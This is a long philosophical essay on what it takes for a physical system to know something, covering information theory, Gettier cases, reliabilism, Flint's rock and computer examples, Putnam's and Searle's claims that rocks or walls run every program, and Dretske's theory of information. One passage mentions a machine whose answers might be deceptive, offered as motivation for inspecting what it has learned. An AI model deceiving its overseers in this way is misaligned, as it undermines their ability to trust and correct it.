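# Information in a physical structure, knowledge, and the regress of circuits that monitor circuits

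## What it means to contain information, to represent and to know

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies what knowledge is and how it differs from a belief that merely happens to be true. Its standard examples are people, but memory chips and maps also hold information about the world, and hardly anyone would say that they know anything. One natural suggestion is that knowing also requires a second component, which keeps track of what the first one is doing. But this second component would also be a physical thing that holds information, so the same question may arise about it.

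Jason Resch's *A minimally conscious program* (2021), a post to the Everything List, an online discussion group, presents three short programs. Each tests whether the red value of one pixel exceeds 128, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 255. In what might be called the idle program, both branches are empty except for a comment, meant for human readers, saying that the program now knows the answer. The acting program runs one routine if the value is above 128 and a different routine if it isn't. The state-changing program enters state X or state Y. The question is whether any of them knows that the pixel is red. Resch asked what else knowledge requires, if not this, and whether a program that knows something is also conscious of it.

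The comments shouldn't count as evidence that the idle program knows anything. A compiler, the software that turns a program into machine instructions, discards comments, and it can also discard the idle program's test because the branches are empty. If the idle program knows anything, it knows it only for the instant when the processor makes the comparison, and the program would do the same thing afterwards whatever the result.

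### How much information

While they run the test, all three programs have information about the pixel, and information theory puts a number on it. The theory starts from uncertainty. Take a variable X that has the value x with probability p(x). Its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where the sum runs over all the values. In lecture slides from UIC (2019), the University of Illinois Chicago, entropy is the average uncertainty in the variable, and also the average number of bits that it takes to describe its value. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin with two heads has an entropy of 0, because there is nothing to be uncertain about.

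Mutual information is the amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who has learned Y.

Suppose that X is the toss of a fair coin and Y is the reading of a sensor that is right 90% of the time, whichever side comes up. MacKay, in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, uses the same model for a noisy disk drive that transmits each bit correctly with probability 1 − f, so here f is 0.1. Before anyone looks at the sensor, the uncertainty is 1 bit. Now the sensor reads heads. The probability of heads has gone up to 0.9 and that of tails has gone down to 0.1, and the uncertainty that remains is

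−(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.137 + 0.332 ≈ 0.47 bits.

A reading of tails also leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the sensor carries 1 − 0.47, or about 0.53 bits, of information about the coin. LibreTexts' *Example- Symmetric Binary Channel* gives this rule as M = I − L, where M is the information that gets through, I is the information that went in, and L is the information lost to errors. Although the sensor is right nine times in ten, it carries less than 0.9 bits because nobody can tell which readings are wrong.

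Mutual information measures how closely two things vary together, regardless of whether a reading of "heads" goes with heads, and this matters for the question of knowledge. If the sensor's wires are swapped so that it is right 10% of the time, it still carries 0.53 bits. A sensor that is always wrong carries a full bit, since anyone who has noticed the pattern can reverse its readings.

Mutual information also depends on a probability distribution, which is not part of the sensor. If the same sensor faces a two-headed coin, the mutual information drops to zero, even though the device hasn't changed. The information in Resch's test depends on the distribution too. If all 256 red values are equally likely, the pixel has 8 bits of entropy, and the branch that the program takes carries almost exactly 1 bit. In a photograph of only bright snow, every pixel passes the test, so the branch carries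 0 bits.

From here on, *carried information* means what could be learned about the state of one thing from the state of another, whether or not anyone learns it. Such information is common. A dent in a car door carries information about the bollard that made it, and even a rock carries traces of its surroundings. If carrying information were enough for knowledge, nearly everything would know a great deal.

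### Content, truth and error

A dent in a car has no content that could be false. If a shopping trolley made the dent and the owner blames a bollard, the mistake is the owner's. A road sign that reads "bridge closed" does have content, which is false if the bridge is open.

Floridi (2010), in *Semantic information and the network theory of account*, analyses content as well-formed and meaningful data about something, which covers maps, diagrams and videos as well as sentences. He counts content as information only if it is true, so false information is no more a kind of information than a false friend is a kind of friend. The philosophers Fred Dretske and Paul Grice also held this view, while Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap argued against it in 1953, as Keith Devlin did later. Floridi reports a growing consensus for the truth condition, though he is a party to the dispute. The choice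 of definition matters little, because even those who count false content as information will agree that it can't be knowledge.

The important distinction is between carrying information and having true content, since a signal can have either property without the other. The sensor with swapped wires carries 0.53 bits about the coin, although most of its readings are false when taken at face value. An example that Floridi borrows from Bertrand Russell shows the opposite case. A watch stopped exactly twelve hours ago, and someone who glances at it now reads the right time. Floridi holds that this person is informed of the time, because the content is true, but doesn't know it. Yet the watch carries zero bits about the time. Its hands stay in the same position whatever the hour, so its reading has zero entropy and therefore none to share with the time of day.

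A *representation* is a state that stands for something to the system that has it, and so can be wrong. The state-changing program shows why the definition needs both parts. Suppose the program is in state X because the pixel is white. A white pixel has red, green and blue values of 255, so it passes the test. If X stands for "the red value is above 128", the program is right, and always will be unless the hardware fails. If X stands for "the pixel is red", the program is wrong, even though the code and the number of bits are the same.

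Resch's comment settles only what X means to Resch. X would mean something to the program only if the program's later use of X made one reading of it correct. If the code ran in a machine that picks ripe tomatoes, and state X triggered the arm, one could at least argue that the machine misrepresents a white plastic bag when it grabs one. One could not argue this about the program alone. Carrying information does not provide the standard of correctness that a representation needs.

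### Knowledge

English uses the verb "know" for knowing a person, knowing how to swim and knowing that something is so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology* (2005) describes the dispute over how closely these are related. The pixel puzzle is about knowing that something is so.

The usual starting point is the analysis of knowledge as justified true belief. Someone knows that P if and only if P is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. The justification condition is meant to exclude luck. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), William flips a coin and feels certain, for no reason, that it will land tails. It does, but he didn't know that it would. Justification in this sense doesn't require that anyone has ever argued for the belief. Most people know that five plus five equals ten, even though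 they couldn't say how they would defend it.

Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, showed that a justified true belief is not always knowledge. Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket, though he doesn't know it. His belief is true and well supported, but his reasons for it have nothing to do with what makes it true. Epistemologists have proposed many extra conditions to deal with such cases, but none of the resulting analyses has won wide acceptance.

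Reliabilists replace justification with a condition on how the belief was formed. A true belief is knowledge if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that yields mostly true beliefs. This makes it easier to credit animals and machines with knowledge, since they don't have to give reasons or even have any. Dretske wanted an account on which a frog or his dog could know things. In a 1989 passage that appears in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, he asked what an animal with a perfectly reliable belief-forming mechanism, and a disposition to act on its beliefs, would gain from a further justification for thinking the mechanism reliable. Anyone who wants to add a monitor should be asked the same question. But reliability doesn't exclude luck either. Suppose Henry drives through a county full of barn facades, happens to look at the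 one real barn, and believes that he sees a barn. His eyesight is reliable and his belief is true, but most epistemologists deny that he knows.

In the pixel case, the process is a comparison of two whole numbers, which is about as reliable as any process gets, and the result is true. So if Resch's programs lack knowledge on a reliabilist account, it must be because they lack belief. On some views, the belief condition is less demanding than it sounds. Colin Radford described a quiz contestant, Albert, who thinks he is guessing when he answers that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603. He gets that and most of the other questions right because he once learned the dates and never forgot them. Radford held that Albert knows the date without believing it. Others reply that he does believe it, tacitly, or that he doesn't know it. There may also be a weak sense of "know" that requires only true belief,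 as when a teacher wonders how many pupils know that Vienna is the capital of Austria. Much talk about what a device "knows" probably uses this weak sense, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets aside because it isn't what theories of knowledge are mainly about.

Floridi thinks belief and reliability aren't enough to turn information into knowledge. On his theory, a network of further questions and answers must also account for the information. He imagines an Oracle who answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a magic coin that always lands on the correct answer, and a Scribe who records the resulting truths in a scroll, such as that Berlin is in Germany and that Germany is in Europe. The source is infallible, and the Scribe is reasonable to trust it. Even so, Floridi holds that the Scribe is informed but doesn't know, because each entry depends only on a coin toss and no entry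 supports or explains another. He calls this verdict uncontroversial, which seems too strong, since a reliabilist would have good reason to count true beliefs from a perfect source as knowledge. The disagreement matters for machines, because many of them, like the scroll, store correct answers without the connections that would explain them.

### Four questions

Whether a system contains information, represents anything, knows anything or is conscious are separate questions that are easy to confuse. The replies to Resch moved almost at once from whether a system knew the colour of a pixel to whether it could suffer or be conscious. The first, from John Clark, proposed creating artificial pain with a program that devotes more and more of its resources to changing a number in a register as that number gets closer to some value. Another member of the list answered that two magnets already do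 this when someone pushes their like poles together, and asked whether they suffer. Terren Suydam thought that a program whose state changes in response to its inputs could reasonably count as conscious "in some elemental way", though only of its own state.

These questions can have different answers. The dent contains information but represents nothing. A false road sign represents something, at least to drivers, but nobody can know the claim on it, because the claim is untrue. If Radford is right, Albert knows a date without being aware that he knows it. Someone dreaming of a fire is conscious but doesn't know of any fire. From here on, the question is whether a system knows, and consciousness comes up only where a theory of it offers an argument relevant to knowledge.

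### When a regress is vicious

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* defines an infinite regress as a series with a first member but no last member, in which each member leads to the next. Many infinite regresses are harmless. Every natural number has a successor, which has its own successor, and this causes no problem for arithmetic. Similarly, if it is true that snow is white, then it is true that it is true that snow is white, and so on without end. Whether snow is white doesn't depend on the later members of that series.

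A regress is vicious when each step can work only if the next one already does. Suppose Anne has no sugar and borrows a bag from Breanna, who had none either and got the bag from Craig, who got it from Devi. If the line of borrowers stops somewhere, the bag came from the last person in it, who now has one bag fewer. If the line never stops, Anne has a bag of sugar that came from nobody. The philosopher Ricki Bliss objects that this is too quick, since we can explain where each person's bag came from by pointing to the next person. But the endless line can't explain why there is any sugar in it. So whether a regress is vicious depends partly on what someone wants explained. Asking what makes any physical state knowledge at all is like asking why there is any sugar, so an endless regress can't answer it.

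The regress most familiar to epistemologists concerns justification. A belief needs a reason, that reason needs another, and the series may never end. Foundationalists argue that it stops at beliefs whose justification doesn't come from other beliefs, while coherentists hold that beliefs in a system support one another. A few philosophers, called infinitists, accept that the series has no end.

Adding a monitor can lead to a regress because the monitor's state is also a physical state that carries information, and carrying information did not seem to be enough for knowledge in the circuit it reads. If a circuit's state becomes knowledge only when a monitor knows about it, then the monitor needs another monitor before it can know anything, and so on.

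## A rock that carries traces of its surroundings

A rock is a useful test of the view that knowledge is just mutual information, because rocks pick up information all the time and do nothing with it. *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (Flint, 2021) began a series of LessWrong forum posts about what it means for knowledge to accumulate in a physical object. Flint wanted a definition in terms of physics that people could apply to a region of space without knowing whether it contained an agent or a computer. He wanted this because people may want to look inside a machine to find out what it has learned, in case its answers are deceptive. Mutual information is an obvious candidate because it doesn't depend on how an object stores information.

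### The computer and its case

Flint imagines a computer with a camera inside a shipping container. The computer scans the container, finds a certain object and records its location in memory. To measure how much information the computer has about the location, an investigator would set up the container many times, with the object in different places, and compare the computer's final state with the object's location. If the object is equally likely to be in any of 16 places, its location has 4 bits of entropy, and after a successful scan the memory carries all 4 bits. The investigator could discover this without knowing which memory cells held the record, or even that the device was a computer, though it would take an enormous number of runs.

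But the light that bounces off the object also reaches the computer's case and everything else with a line of sight to the object. Each photon that lands may excite an electron or break a chemical bond, so over time the object leaves an imprint on the case that depends on where the object is. If each of the 16 places leaves a different imprint, the case carries 4 bits too. That is the most that anything could carry about the object's location, so by this measure the computer can't know more about it than its own case does, or a rock in the corner. Flint also describes a rock in orbit around the Earth, which would pick up a huge amount of information about human affairs from the light the planet reflects.

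His other counterexample concerns self-knowledge. A computer that used an electron microscope to draw a circuit diagram of its own processor would surely be learning something. Yet the information that any variable X carries about itself is

I(X;X) = H(X) − H(X|X) = H(X)

because someone who has learned X has no uncertainty left about X. So the computer already has perfect information about itself before it switches on the microscope, and so does a rock. Suppose the processor has ten switches, each equally likely to be on or off, and the memory starts out blank. The computer as a whole has 10 bits of entropy. It still has 10 bits once the diagram is in memory, since the diagram is a copy and adds no new uncertainty. The measure hasn't moved, although the computer has just found out how its processor works.

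One commenter asked whether a part of the computer might be accumulating information about the rest. It might, since in the example the mutual information between the memory and the processor rises from 0 to 10 bits during the scan. This measure seems relevant, but it requires the investigator to choose which two parts to compare, and Flint had hoped to assume as little as possible about what was inside the region. Two parts of a rock can also share information. If a crack runs all the way through, much of the pattern on one face can be predicted from the pattern on the other.

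Flint concluded that information is necessary but not sufficient for knowledge, and that what the rock lacks has to do with whether its information is useful and accessible.

### Can the rock know in a minimal sense?

Some readers accepted that the rock knows things. A commenter called duck_master, replying to Flint, held that mutual information is basically the right definition of knowledge about the world, but that how much an object knows depends on the level at which someone describes it. On this view, the rock described as a quantum object knows about human affairs, because a long enough examination of its particles would reveal them, while the rock described as an ordinary object knows only its rough chemistry and the history of its largest fractures. Another commenter recommended starting from very basic notions of knowledge, under which any mutual information counts, and building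 up to the kinds that people care about.

This position is consistent, and it doesn't have to say how much more than a rock something must be before it can know. It also explains why people disagree about the rock, since they may have different levels of description in mind. But it makes the word "know" much less useful. A blood sample would know the diagnosis before the doctor did. The position also leaves no room for error, since a trace of light, like the dent in the car door, can't be false. When someone asked how knowledge could ever be absent on this view, duck_master replied that knowledge of a particular fact can be absent, but knowledge as a whole can't.

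The definition doesn't work for mathematics either. The statement that one plus one is two has probability 1, so it has zero entropy and no mutual information with anything, yet most people know it. This also counts against the claim that mutual information is always necessary for knowledge. For abstract facts, duck_master proposed testing whether an agent would answer a suitable question correctly or bet heavily on the right answer. By this test, duck_master knew the product of 384,384 and 20,201 only after typing it into a calculator. A rock doesn't answer questions or place bets, and duck_master admitted having almost no intuition about when a rock would know a theorem, unless the proof were carved into it.

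Flint replied that he needed a narrower notion. The owner of a robot vacuum cleaner might want to switch it off if it had worked out a sophisticated theory of human psychology, but would have less reason to worry if it had only recorded videos of people, even if the videos contained all the data needed to derive such a theory. duck_master then suggested that knowledge is ready for action when its representation is simple enough for an agent to act on without much difficulty. A computer that kept only cryptographic hashes of what it saw, which are scrambled summaries that nobody can feasibly reverse, would have information that it couldn't act on. Flint agreed that readiness for action matters but doubted that simplicity explains it. He pointed out that notches on a piece of wood recording the moon's path over many nights are very simple, but a textbook on Newtonian mechanics is much more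 useful, even as a computer file in a complicated format.

Chloe Thompson, another commenter on Flint's post, tried to make the cost of decoding precise. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x, and K(x|r) is the length of the shortest program that does so when it has r as an input. Thompson proposed that an object in state r contains

K(x) − K(x|r)

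worth of knowledge about x. This has the advantage of applying to one rock and one fact, without a probability distribution. Someone who found a rock from space with an inscription on it could say whether the inscription contained knowledge without learning who or what made it. The drawback, which Thompson saw as a strength, is that accidents count. A dot that someone puts on a map at random would contain knowledge if it happened to mark the right spot, and this is the kind of luck that an account of knowledge should exclude. Thompson soon had doubts about the proposal for a different reason. It measures how long the decoding program is, not how long it takes to run, and a very short program can take centuries.

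### Is the trace really there?

A different reply is that the case carries far less information than Flint supposes, because so many other things affect its surface. One commenter made the point with a one-time pad, a method of encryption that combines a message with a random key. Let A be a fair bit, for instance whether the object is in the left or right half of the container. Let C be the state of one chemical bond on the case, and let B stand for everything else that could have altered that bond. Suppose

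C = A xor B

which means that C is 0 if A and B are the same and 1 if they differ. If B is also a fair bit, independent of A, then a reading of C = 0 could come from A = 0 and B = 0 or from A = 1 and B = 1, and the two are equally likely. The same goes for C = 1. So an investigator who reads C has 1 bit of uncertainty about A, exactly as before, and I(A;C) = 1 − 1 = 0. For an investigator who already knows B, however, C settles the matter, and I(A;C|B) = 1 bit.

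The bond is in the same physical state either way. Whether it carries any information about the object depends on what else is certain, which corrects the idea that the information is simply contained in the case. In the example, neither B nor C alone carries any information about A, but together they carry 1 bit. The commenter granted that the imprint would count as a record, as it does on photographic film, for someone who knew the other influences firmly enough.

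Noise reduces the information in a trace, but the example doesn't show that real noise removes all of it. A perfectly fair B is a special case, and people who need one for encryption have to work to produce it. Suppose instead that B flips the bond only 40% of the time. Then C matches A 60% of the time and carries about 0.03 bits of information about A. That is very little, but a case has a great many bonds. If 1,000 of them behave like this and their disturbances are independent, an investigator who goes with the majority will be wrong less than once in a billion runs. More bonds wouldn't help if a single disturbance flipped them all together, so how much information survives depends on the physics of the disturbances.

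The one-time pad is also a problem for using noise to distinguish the case from the computer. Many computers encrypt their disks. Such a disk may carry no information about the object for an investigator without the key, even though the computer can look up the object's location whenever its program needs it. If the reply shows that the case doesn't know where the object is, the same reasoning would show that the disk contains no record of the object's location.

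Other commenters thought the important difference was how fragile the trace is. To find the object's position from the case, an investigator would have to detect very subtle differences between electrons and bonds, and could not do so with slightly cruder instruments. The computer's memory would still be readable with much cruder ones. One of these commenters similarly argued that moving a rock on the moon by a couple of atoms would change the details of its imprint, whereas a ship's crew would draw the same map if their ship had started a couple of atoms to the left.

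This identifies a physical difference that engineers work hard to create. A memory cell keeps its 1 or 0 despite small changes in voltage and temperature. A lens helps too, by sending light from each direction to a separate spot on the sensor, while a spot on the case receives light from all directions at once. But robustness can't be what turns information into knowledge, because many things that know nothing carry robust traces. A dinosaur's footprint in stone has lasted for more than sixty million years, and anyone can see it from across a room. If the object had left a large dent in the rock in Flint's container, the information would be as robust as anything in the computer, but few people would be more inclined to say that the rock knew what hit it.

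### A rock that runs every program

Perhaps the rock lacks knowledge because it doesn't process its information. Functionalism in the philosophy of mind is the view that to have a mind is to have internal states that cause one another, and cause behaviour, in the right pattern, whatever the material. On a computational version of this view, anything that runs the right program has a mind. But the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued, in an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, that the rock runs every program, including the one on the computer in the container. If he is right, running a program doesn't distinguish the computer from the rock.

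More exactly, he argued that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is a finite list of states and a rule that fixes which state follows which. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) illustrates the idea with a machine that Alan Turing described in 1950. A wheel clicks round by a third of a turn every second, so it has three positions, q1, q2 and q3. A brake can hold it still, and a lamp comes on in one of the positions. With the brake off, the wheel goes from q1 to q2 to q3 and back to q1.

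Putnam held that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from natural clocks are always altering it slightly. So over six seconds, a rock passes through six different states, r1 to r6. We can count the rock as being in q1 whenever it is in r1 or r4, in q2 whenever it is in r2 or r5, and in q3 whenever it is in r3 or r6.

| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
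|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of the rock | r1 | r2 | r3 | r4 | r5 | r6 |
| State of the automaton | q1 | q2 | q3 | q1 | q2 | q3 |

Under this mapping, the rock goes through the same sequence as the wheel, and each of its states brings about the next. The same method works for an automaton with a million states if the observation lasts long enough. If running the right program were enough for having a mind, a rock would have every possible mind.

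The state "r1 or r4" groups different physical states together, but so does a 1 in a memory chip, which covers a vast number of different arrangements of electrons. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, declined to rely on the objection that such a grouping isn't a proper physical state, because he saw no objective way to separate natural states from unnatural ones.

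Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, reached a similar conclusion with a less technical argument. He claimed that some pattern of molecular movements in the wall behind him had the same formal structure as the word processor Wordstar, so the wall was running Wordstar. If the wall was big enough, it was running every program, including any that the brain runs. His main argument, which didn't depend on this claim, was that a computer needs only states that someone can treat as 0s and 1s, so engineers could in principle build one out of pigeons, water pipes, or cats and cheese. A carburettor can't be made out of pigeons, because it has to produce a certain physical effect. Searle inferred that being a 0 or a 1 depends on an observer and is not a physical property, just as an object of the right shape functions as a chair only for those who use it as one.

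Searle extended this to information. With an ordinary computer, people encode the input and interpret the output. When someone sees a car coming, by contrast, light sets off electrochemical reactions that end in a particular visual experience, with no symbols for anyone to interpret. He concluded that the brain doesn't process information in the sense cognitive scientists intend. Anyone who disagrees must explain who reads the symbols. Some philosophers reply that the inner reader can be broken down into stupider and stupider ones. Multiplying six by eight reduces to adding, and adding reduces to operations simple enough for a switch. Searle answered that someone must still count the switch's positions as 0 and 1.

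### What the rock would have done

Chalmers replied that Putnam's mapping covers only what the rock actually did, whereas an automaton's rules also specify what would have happened in other circumstances. To implement the wheel, a system must go to q2 whenever it is in q1, however it got there. The rock fails this requirement because, if a lorry had driven past in the second second, it might have gone from r1 into a state that isn't on the list. Putnam had argued that someone with complete knowledge could predict the next state from the present one, but his prediction also used information about the rock's surroundings at the later time. Chalmers objected that a prediction using this information shows little about what the rock's own state causes. An automaton may also have states that a particular run never reaches, and Putnam's mapping has no rock states to assign to them.

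Chalmers then showed that a small addition gets around these objections. Suppose the rock contains a clock, a part that goes through a fixed series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, a part that stays in whatever position it is put. A radioactive impurity might serve as the clock and a scratch on the surface as the dial. If the automaton has states q4 and q5 that never came up, the mapping can assign them to the states the clock would have gone through with the dial in another position. With this addition, the rock does implement every automaton that has no inputs. Chalmers accepted this result and concluded that such automata are too simple to describe a mind, since all they can do is go through a fixed sequence of states, as a wind-up toy could.

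A rock with a reliable clock doesn't implement the wheel once the wheel has a brake as an input. When the brake is on, a wheel in q1 must stay in q1, but the rock goes from r1 to r2 regardless. But if an object keeps a complete list of its inputs, each history of inputs puts it in a different state, and a mapping can assign each history to the state that the automaton would have reached. If the object also has a dial and gives the right outputs, it implements any automaton with those outputs. Chalmers considered a machine that always prints zero and another that works out whether a number is prime and then prints zero anyway. If the first machine has a dial and keeps a list of its inputs, it also counts as implementing the second, which he found counterintuitive.

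His remedy was to require structure inside the states. In what he called a combinatorial state automaton, each state has several components. Each component corresponds to a separate region of the physical system, and its next value depends on the present values of the others. For the trick with the list to work now, every region would have to keep a record of every other region as well as itself, so a system with three parts would triple in size at each step. After 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large. No rock does this, though Chalmers admitted that such a system is logically possible and that he had no precise rule for excluding it. He still seems to have answered Putnam about physical objects. A wall doesn't run Wordstar, because nothing one could do to the wall would make it respond as Wordstar responds to a keystroke.

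It is less clear that Chalmers answered Searle. Searle expected that a tighter definition of computation could rule out the claim that a wall runs Wordstar, but he thought the deeper problem would remain. A circuit's output voltage might be high only when both of its input voltages are high. The circuit computes "and" if high means 1, but "or" if high means 0, and the voltages don't favour either reading. Chalmers would say that the circuit implements both automata and that both descriptions are objectively correct. This keeps computation objective but leaves open which of the two the circuit is "really" computing. Shagrir argues that the available theories of implementation allow one system to implement several complex automata at the same time. If implementing the right automaton were sufficient for a mind, such a system might have several minds.

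### Bishop's robot

Bishop probably gave the strongest answer to the appeal to counterfactuals. He argued that over a limited period, with the inputs known in advance, any open system can go through the same sequence of states as a given program, and that this sequence is all that could matter to experience. He didn't defend the stronger claim that every system implements every automaton. Suppose a robot has a vivid experience of a red square in front of it. Its program contains many branches for other inputs, but the robot never uses them because the square stays put. If we delete the unused branches one at a time, the robot ends up going through a fixed sequence of states, and under Putnam's mapping, a rock goes through the same sequence.

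If the complete robot has an experience and the clockwork one has none, the experience must fade or stop somewhere in the series of robots between them. But each robot differs from the next only by a piece of program that neither of them ran. Bishop finds it incredible that deleting that unused piece could affect what the robot feels at that moment. Chalmers noted that the philosopher Tim Maudlin had raised a similar difficulty in 1989, and said that it needed separate treatment.

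This argument has some force when applied to consciousness, because an experience seems to depend on what is going on at the time. But whether the robot knows that the square is red depends partly on what it would have reported if the square had been blue. Suppose the square is equally likely to be red, blue, green or yellow, and the robot follows the red branch whenever the right one is missing. With all its branches, the robot's report carries 2 bits about the colour. Removing the blue branch reduces this to 1.5 bits, removing the green branch as well reduces it to about 0.81, and removing the yellow branch too leaves none. The robot loses its knowledge gradually, because each removal leaves it unable to tell red from one more colour, until it resembles the watch that stopped twelve hours ago.

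Bishop also considers a robot with a fault between its camera and its image store, so that the store always shows a red square. He argues from this case that losing sensitivity to input can't remove the experience. But a robot with this fault clearly doesn't know that there is a red square in front of it, even when there is one. So how a system would respond to different input can matter to what it knows, even if it can't matter to what it experiences. A rock that matches the robot's sequence of states for six seconds has none of the abilities relevant to knowledge.

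### Is the information only in the reader?

If computation depended on an observer, one might expect the same of information. But the argument doesn't carry over to correlations. Consider a rock in a sealed box and a coin that someone tosses in another room. After one toss, anyone can declare that the rock's present state means "heads" and be right. If they have to fix the meanings in advance and the tosses go on, they will be right about half the time. There is a general rule behind this. Let X be the exact state of the rock, Y the result of the toss, and g(X) whatever label a reader attaches to the state. Then

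I(g(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

since someone who knows the exact state can work out the label, and so can't be worse off than someone who has only the label. If the rock and the coin are independent, the right-hand side is 0, and no way of reading the rock will find information about the coin.

Putnam's mapping seems to break this rule only because he draws it up afterwards. To decide that r4 means q1, he must already know that the wheel is in q1 in the fourth second, so whatever the mapping reveals about the wheel comes from him. Here the information is only in the reader. The imprint on the computer's case is different, because an investigator could learn the pattern from some runs and use it to find the object in new ones. Correlations also depend less on labels than computations do. Swapping the names "high" and "low" turns "and" into "or", but it doesn't change the mutual information, just as swapping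 the sensor's wires didn't.

Someone still has to decide which variables to compare and how finely to measure them, and, as the example of the one-time pad showed, the result also depends on a probability distribution. The information is real despite this, just as a car's motion is real even though its speed depends on a choice of reference frame. But some claims about information are firmer than others as a result. In the container, the distribution comes from the frequencies in repeated runs. The orbiting rock has been around for only one history of the human race, so the number of bits it carries about human affairs depends on a model of what else might have happened, and reasonable people could arrive at very different numbers.

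Searle's argument is most persuasive about meaning. He allowed that people could discover patterns in the brain or elsewhere in nature, and denied only that a pattern is a symbol before someone uses it as one. Chris_Leong, in the comments on Flint's post, thought that whether a piece of storage contains knowledge likewise depends on the ways of interpreting it that exist in its environment. Flint asked whether there was then no objective difference between an ordinary space rock and an alien artefact inscribed with deep truths about the universe in a form that any intelligent species could decode. Chris_Leong suggested measuring how simple a decoder could be and how much of the world its output would help to predict. That would separate the artefact from the rock, but only by bringing in someone who wants to predict something. The ordinary rock carries information whether or not anyone reads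 it, but it has no use for it, so nothing about the rock makes one reading of its traces right and another wrong.

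## A thermometer and a thermostat

A rock's state depends a little on almost everything around it. A thermometer's makers design one feature, such as the height of a column of liquid, to depend on the temperature and very little else. So if reliability turns information into knowledge, a good thermometer should know the temperature. A thermostat seems to have an even better claim to knowledge, since it also switches the heating on and off.

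### What a single reading carries

Fred Dretske worked out a detailed theory of what an instrument's reading carries in his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. In a summary of the book, Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, objected that mutual information is an average over all the signals that might arrive, and that content has no average. The news that a grandmother has had a stroke and the news that a daughter is getting married may each have a certain number of bits, but there is nothing halfway between them for a family to learn. He wanted to know what one particular signal reveals about its source. His answer was that a signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

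P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1

where k is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is some petrol left only if the reading makes it certain that there is, and it wasn't certain already.

This is much stricter than a count of bits. When the sensor that is right 90% of the time reads heads, it doesn't carry the information that the coin landed heads, because the probability of heads is only 0.9. If a sensor is always wrong, its reading of heads carries the information that the coin landed tails. A thermometer stuck at 20°C carries no information about the temperature, even in a room at 20°C, for the same reason as the stopped watch. If two rooms both happen to be at 72°F, the thermometer in one carries no information about the other, because it would have read 72°F whatever the temperature next door.

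Dretske had three reasons for demanding certainty. First, if a probability of 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that a ball is red and the information that it is large without carrying the information that it is red and large. If each has a probability of 0.91 and the two are independent, the probability of both is only about 0.83. Second, information could be lost through copying. If each copy of a yes-or-no message matches the one before it with probability 0.91, the second copy matches the original with probability 0.91² + 0.09², or about 0.84, which is below the threshold even though each step is above it. Certainty avoids this and preserves what Dretske called the xerox principle, that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. Third, with any lower threshold, having the information that something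 is true would not be enough for knowing it. If someone draws a ball at random from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, nobody can know from this alone that it is red.

One objection is that no instrument makes anything certain. Springs weaken, wires corrode, and scientists since the eighteenth century have expected some random error to remain whatever they do. If information requires a probability of 1, perhaps no thermometer has ever carried information and nobody has ever known anything by looking.

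Dretske replied that engineers always treat some conditions as fixed when they calculate how much information a gauge carries. He called these *channel conditions*. The stiffness of the gauge's spring is one, so possible changes in it don't count as noise. If every logical possibility counted, including pranksters and malevolent gods, there would be nothing but noise. Similarly, a refrigerator can be empty even though it contains air, because the air doesn't count as contents.

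This seems right about how people talk, but it makes the demand for certainty less strict than it sounds. Dretske also held that someone with one ticket in a fair lottery of a million can't know before the draw that it will lose, because some chance of winning remains. A gauge's chance of failing today may easily be greater than one in a million, yet he treated it as zero. He could answer that the draw is part of the source and the spring is part of the channel, but he admitted that where we put the line between them is partly arbitrary or pragmatic. So whether a thermometer carries the information that it is 20°C depends partly on which failures we take seriously.

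### Belief caused by information

According to Jaeger (2004), the core of Dretske's theory is that someone knows that s is F if and only if they believe it and the information that s is F causes or sustains their belief. Dretske meant this to cover only perceptual knowledge of things that might have been otherwise, so it doesn't have to explain how anyone knows that one plus one is two.

Dretske used an example to explain how information, rather than a sound or a flash of light, can cause something. A friend has agreed to knock three times quickly, pause, and knock three times again. The pattern carries the information that the friend has arrived, and if the pattern makes the person inside believe this, then the information causes the belief. The same knocks may frighten away a fly, but any equally loud knocks would have done the same, so the information plays no part. If the person inside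 would have believed it was the friend whatever the pattern, and someone else might have been at the door, they don't know who is there.

Smith's belief about the man with ten coins in his pocket isn't knowledge on this account. The president's assurance couldn't carry the information that Jones would get the job, because Jones didn't get it. The account also doesn't require the believer to be generally sensible. A gullible man might believe anyone who told him there were three elephants in the garden, but he still knows they are there if he sees them.

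A working thermometer has the information, so it must lack belief. Dretske thought that instruments fall short of belief in two ways. First, nothing can carry the information that a room is warm unless the room is warm, whereas people can believe falsehoods. Second, anything that carries a piece of information also carries whatever follows from it by a law of nature. A signal that carries the information that a glass contains water also carries the information that it contains oxygen atoms, but someone can believe that the glass contains water without having heard of oxygen. Similarly, the reading on a traditional voltmeter depends on the voltage, the current in its coil and the tension in its spring, and the meter can't single out one of these. Still, Dretske found traces of mentality in the information that instruments carry, and thought that people differ from instruments in how they encode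 and use it.

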